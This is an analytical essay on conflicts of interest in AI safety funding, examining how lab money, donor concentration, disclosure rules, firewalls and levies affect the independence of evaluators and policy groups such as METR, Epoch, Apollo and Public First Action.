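If the argument is right, groups that recommend binding limits on frontier labs should grow more slowly than the rest of the field over the next five years. For now the evidence is anecdotal and mixed. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, an essay that expects the new money to be good on balance, complains that many people already spend more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. If so, the prospect of money is changing behaviour before most of it has arrived.

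Belonging to the network of AI companies, evaluators and effective altruist charities evidently doesn't stop people from attacking its richest company, Anthropic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses Guidelight, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, to show how intertwined evaluators are with industry and these charities. Yet Guidelight's co-founder, Steven Adler, told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

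### Those who create a risk should pay for its oversight

Anthropic made a version of this argument with its first gift, saying that companies building AI have a responsibility to help ensure that it serves the public good. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a scathing critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees spending their wealth on improving their own industry, which they know better than anyone. The principle is appealing because otherwise taxpayers, or charities with no connection to AI, pay to monitor a risk from which others profit.

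But a duty to pay doesn't include a right to choose the overseer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses. Unlike a donor, those companies can't stop paying when an inspector finds a fault. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a funder's argument for grants from outside the labs, adds that labs have an incentive to prefer safety measures that also improve their finances. Wenar himself thought donors would struggle to resist competitive pressure without some way of holding the whole industry to account. The principle is a good argument for a compulsory levy, but it supports a voluntary gift only to the extent that the donor gives up the power to choose the overseer and withdraw the money.

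### Refusal can mean depending on someone else

A group that turns down lab money still needs funding, and may end up with a single donor that has its own agenda. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes no contributions from frontier AI companies or personal donations from their employees. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which says it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and has asked other donors to help correct its blind spots.

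A group that takes a lab's money can still have several funders, as Public First Action does. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. Anthropic's second gift raised its share to at most 40%. Losing Anthropic's funding would hurt the group but probably wouldn't force it to close.

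Several donors offer little protection, however, if their wealth depends on the same shares. Within days of Anthropic's stock market listing, its share price fell from about $95 to $87.64. Canelakes calculated that this reduced the estimated value of the company's and its employees' charitable commitments by $12 billion. A group funded by a lab, its staff and a foundation that holds its shares could lose all three sources at once. Effective altruists have some experience of this, because many nonprofits were counting on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that the movement had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Lab money reduces dependence most when the rest of the budget comes from outside AI.

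### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a policy group has $5 million a year, a frontier lab offers it another $2 million, and the group's influence equals its budget multiplied by its audience's trust. Accepting would raise the budget to $7 million, so the group would gain influence only if trust fell by less than 2/7, or about 29%.

If other donors withdraw $1 million in protest, the budget rises only to $6 million and the limit drops to 1/6, or about 17%. In general, the limit is the net gain in funding divided by the new budget. This formula is suspect, however, because it implies that a group with $500,000 could accept the same $2 million, lose almost 80% of its audience's trust and still come out ahead.

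The model treats all influence as good, but if the money biases the group's work, a larger budget spreads the mistakes further. The model also assumes a single audience. If trust falls by 10% among congressional staff and by 50% among journalists, and both audiences matter equally, the average loss is 30%, just over the first limit, so the group should refuse. But a group that works only with Congress should accept, while one that relies on the press has a stronger reason to refuse.

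If the lab stops paying after a year, the budget immediately returns to its earlier level, but the lost trust may take much longer to recover. Refusing the money may also protect less trust than the model implies. METR declines money from AI companies and their executives, but Bak-Coleman still cited its staff's ties to another evaluator when questioning the field's independence.

### Advocacy and research

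The answer differs for advocacy and research groups because their audiences want different things from them. Public First Action states which policies it wants, and a legislator who reads its material expects to hear one side. Anthropic's money helps the group promote its position more widely without disguising it. The money would do harm if the group quietly dropped a demand that Anthropic disliked, or if it hid the donor, which the law allows a 501(c)(4) to do. The money can also make rival campaigns such as PauseAI's harder to hear, even when the group that accepts it does nothing wrong.

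Research is valuable because the findings could have come out differently. An evaluator's report that an AI system is safe is useful only if the evaluator would have been equally willing to call it dangerous. A research group can therefore tolerate a much smaller loss of trust than an advocacy group can, and it has to worry more about bias, which the model leaves out. When the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, recently wrote that labs should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", Bak-Coleman asked who funds those twelve organisations.

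Many think tanks do both research and advocacy. The Center for a New American Security told Politico that it takes no institutional positions on policy. But in 2020 Open Philanthropy made a grant specifically for the work of one of the center's researchers, Paul Scharre, who has since advocated licensing advanced AI. When RAND's Jeff Alstott sent out his licensing proposal in 2023, he stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Readers who knew he worked at RAND would probably still have given the proposal some of the trust that RAND's research had earned. A think tank that does both kinds of work should hold its funding to the standard for research, even when the grant pays for advocacy.

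## Rules meant to protect independence

A safeguard can work as intended and still leave other sources of bias in place. A ban on company grants, for instance, still allows grants from a foundation that owns AI shares. The table lists the common safeguards, what each one blocks, and what it misses.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing company money | A company's threat to cancel its grant | Staff money, investor-linked money, free model access |
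| Caps and varied funding | Sudden loss of most of the budget | Donors who all hold shares in the same labs |
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of the money | Anything that shaped the work before publication |
| Firewalls and publication rights | Edits and vetoes by the funder | Selection by funders, self-censorship |
| Conditions on gifts | Particular uses of the money, or pay tied to results | Hope of the next grant |
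| Recusal and limits on shares | Personal gain by a staff member | The whole institution's dependence |
| Pooled funds and levies | A company choosing its own assessor | Interests that all the payers share |

### Refusal, caps and varied funding

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that wants to curb the power of large technology companies, takes no money from corporate donors and is funded by foundation grants. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, accepts gifts from individuals but refuses money from any for-profit organisation, along with any funding that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. As written, the IAPS rule allows a donation from an Anthropic engineer, and both groups' rules allow a grant from a foundation with a stake in Anthropic. IAPS could still refuse either gift under its rule, but only if it believed the gift might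 compromise its independence.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing frontier labs, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The IAPS rule doesn't cover executives. But a company that disliked an AVERI audit could withdraw its credits, and AVERI would then have to pay to use its models.

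A cap on industry funding lets a group accept the money while limiting the harm if donors withdraw it. The evaluation nonprofit METR once said it was open to gifts from lab employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. That cap is high, because a group just below it would have to replace almost half its budget if those donors left. A group with a 10% cap could probably get through the year on its reserves.

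Counting donors is a poor substitute for a cap, as Epoch AI's *Funders* shows. Epoch, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists nine donors on that page. Coefficient Giving's grants add up to about $47.8 million, and the other donations with stated amounts come to about $2.2 million, so one donor has supplied roughly 96% of the total. (The sum leaves out a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size and Epoch's income from contracts.)

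### Disclosure

Epoch's page lists donors of $70,000 or more and work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch also discloses there that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. But the page doesn't give prices for the work, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI, for example, supplies 1% or 20% of Epoch's income.

The timing of a disclosure can matter as much as its detail. In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch acknowledged the support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, explained on LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to much of the problem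 set, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about its role. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

Epoch now promises to disclose "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry", neither of which it disclosed in 2024. The promise sets no deadline, and the mathematicians had already done their work on FrontierMath when readers learned who had paid for it. A group can keep such a promise only by refusing contracts that forbid disclosure.

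Disclosure also caused a dispute among campaigners for openness at AI companies. In 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* described Public First Action, an advocacy group that Anthropic had given millions, as a "dark money" vehicle. The group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Its only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had barred the use of its gift in federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors whose names voters could not find out. Anthropic's condition kept its own money out of the campaign but, as a side effect, left anonymous donors to fund the group's election spending.

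Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard, but that's a weak defence for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, named all the donors to its super PAC, although it also funds an advocacy group that keeps its donors secret.

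Even a full list of donors can be misleading. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future. He gives in a "personal capacity", while OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterm elections. A voter who reads the filing can see that Brockman donated but has to guess whether OpenAI approves.

In July 2026 the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to industry. Both study how companies distort science. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), they argued that technology companies now pay for so much work on AI ethics that the field needs the norms medicine already has. About 170 people had signed the letter by then. Its list of ties, quoted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026), includes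 grants, jobs, consultancies, shares, free access to data or models, and "close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies".

Victor Kumar's *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) accepts the letter's main request but objects to parts of the rest. Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no industry money, thinks the clause on personal relationships is too broad. Kumar also says the letter's call for retroactive disclosure would apply a norm that did not exist when the authors submitted their papers, and thinks a failure to disclose may deserve a correction rather than a retraction.

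Kumar is probably right about retraction, since an undeclared grant doesn't make an argument unsound. The objection to disclosing friendships is weaker, because friendships and past romances are a large part of what critics hold against METR. In the comments, Patrick Lin, who has industry ties and signed the letter, doubted that anyone could work out who had sponsored 20 years of conference trips. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested a public register where each author lists interests as they arise. This would also deal with the retroactive problem, because readers of an old paper could look up its author's later ties without the journal changing anything.

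Kumar's larger fear is that disclosure will lead to bans. Callender, replying to a similar worry, said the letter was a call for "transparency, not disassociation", and mentioned a middle course at the University of California, where an offer of tobacco money triggers a special review. The two also disagreed about how much harm industry funding could do. Kumar said most writing on AI in the field is already hostile, and thought a few funded enthusiasts would hardly change the balance. Callender answered that a handful of scientists were enough to spread doubt about climate change, because their work reached Congress and the press. Callender has the better argument for policy work, since a lobbyist needs only one respectable paper to cite.

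### Firewalls, publication rights and conditions

AI Now says that its funders do not choose its research areas or influence its findings. Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. A rule like this stops a funder from cutting a paragraph, but the funder still decides whether to give more money, as Coefficient Giving did in October 2026 when it decided to give Epoch another $22.7 million.

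Publication rights matter most when a company supplies secret information, as Anthropic did for two METR reviews of its August 2026 risk report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The review called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so the veto power evidently didn't make the review favorable.

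The unused veto is not very reassuring, however, because readers see only the reviews that a company lets through. The second review had better terms. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

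Both donors and recipients can set conditions on gifts. A donor can forbid certain uses, as Anthropic did with election work. A recipient can insist on unrestricted gifts, which is broadly AI Now's practice, or refuse any payment that depends on the result. These conditions govern money the group has already secured, so a director worried about next year's renewal has the same reasons for caution with or without them.

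### Recusal and limits on shareholdings

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asks the companies that hire it to pay the market rate. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo accepts no work in which its pay depends on the outcome, and no other grants or investments from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in such a company must stay out of that evaluation.

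There is a decent case for this approach, since a company that pays the market price for a service is not doing the seller a favour. But Apollo still has a reason to please the client, because it wants the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books and ignored signs of fraud. Apollo's ban on extra grants is aimed at almost exactly this problem, but it cannot address the fee for the evaluation itself.

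Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. Staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could overlap with their work, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to handle each conflict, which may mean telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or recusing the staff member entirely. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list and must report gifts worth more than $50.

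These are good rules for personal conflicts, such as a programme officer whose husband runs a charity, but they don't address the conflict that most troubles critics, the donors' stake in Anthropic. Recusal means handing a decision to a colleague who has no conflict, and there is no such colleague when the same couple's money pays for nearly everything.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' association, has a standard for independence called AEF-1. Members of the project pointed it out to the critic Joe Bak-Coleman in reply to his first attack on the field, and he criticizes it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). AEF-1's test is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors, so it misses anyone who left last month or is about to join. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48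 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman found real gaps in AEF-1. When METR assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing, an evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No". METR reported the talks in its own disclosure section, which was more than AEF-1 required. The standard bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. The evaluator need only disclose a competitor's equity stake. Both gaps look easy to close, the first by adding a look-back period and a question about job talks, and the second by adding a sentence that bars control by competitors.

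### Pooled funds and levies

Koivula and Tlaie would remove the company's power to choose its assessor. They propose that frontier labs pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit would select and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. If each lab contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a lab that spends $19 billion would pay about $10 million and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million.

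At least one likely contributor, Anthropic, is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

A lab could stop paying into a voluntary fund. With a compulsory levy, the government would control the money, which suits a safety inspector much better than a group that campaigns against the government's AI policy. Either kind of fund also works best when the task is well defined. Assessors can qualify by showing technical skill, but there is no equivalent test for think tanks, so a committee dividing $50 million among them would be choosing which ideas to support, just as other funders do.

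Leicht proposes a different separation, between evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations. Many evaluators share funders with these groups, which lets opponents say that one grantee is campaigning for another's income. Leicht would make evaluators more strictly commercial, to be hired by governments or civil society groups with no stake in the business. This would answer the complaint about lobbying, though an evaluator with shareholders would have a new reason to please its customers.

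### METR, where the rules are strict and the doubts remain

METR has stricter funding rules than most groups. It refuses money from AI companies, and it has replaced its earlier cap on gifts from lab employees with a ban. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" extend the ban to donations that an employee asks a charitable fund to make.

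Money linked to AI investors still reaches METR. Its listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the AI investor Eric Schmidt, and donors acting on the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn largely finances. METR also uses a significant number of free tokens, the units in which labs sell access to their models.

Whether Coefficient Giving funds METR is less clear than some critics suggest. METR's list of funders doesn't name it, but the list also mentions "many others". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a Coefficient-funded RAND programme. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof. RAND and METR had already collaborated on another project, which gave RAND an ordinary reason to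 choose METR. If Gyges is right about the grant, METR indirectly received investor-linked money, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Gyges objects mainly to personal ties between METR's staff and AI company employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to these employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that METR's staff should meet the same standard. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

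Bak-Coleman quotes a test for such cases from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether, if METR published them, a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is good for deciding whether one researcher should work on one report, but METR has to imagine the outsider's answer, and the test examines staff one at a time. Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole network of investors, charities and evaluators, and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. Most would probably trust the assessment less. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would at least mean that METR no longer judged them itself.

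Companies may influence researchers more through access than through money or friendship. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concedes that its need for good working relationships with companies affected how it designed the process. One result was a "silent exit option" for the participants. Refusing company cash did not prevent this influence, and a donor list would not have revealed it.

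The dependence has since grown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools, along with company equipment and desks in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial standard. Working at Anthropic's desks is harder to reconcile with operational independence, though any embedded inspector would have the same difficulty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the role to that of supervisors inside banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

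METR's published work still gives some reason to trust it. Besides the harsh October review, METR wrote in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. An evaluator afraid of losing its desks could easily have left that out.

METR appears not to have answered either critic directly. Before the dispute, it had said in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. This partly answers Gyges, who accuses METR of letting Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors stand, but it dates from before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Nine days after Gyges's essay, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity and without mentioning the dispute, warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" went beyond what the science could support.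 *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) also argued that safety standards cannot rest on opaque judgement. METR's personal ties matter less if outsiders can check more of the evidence themselves.
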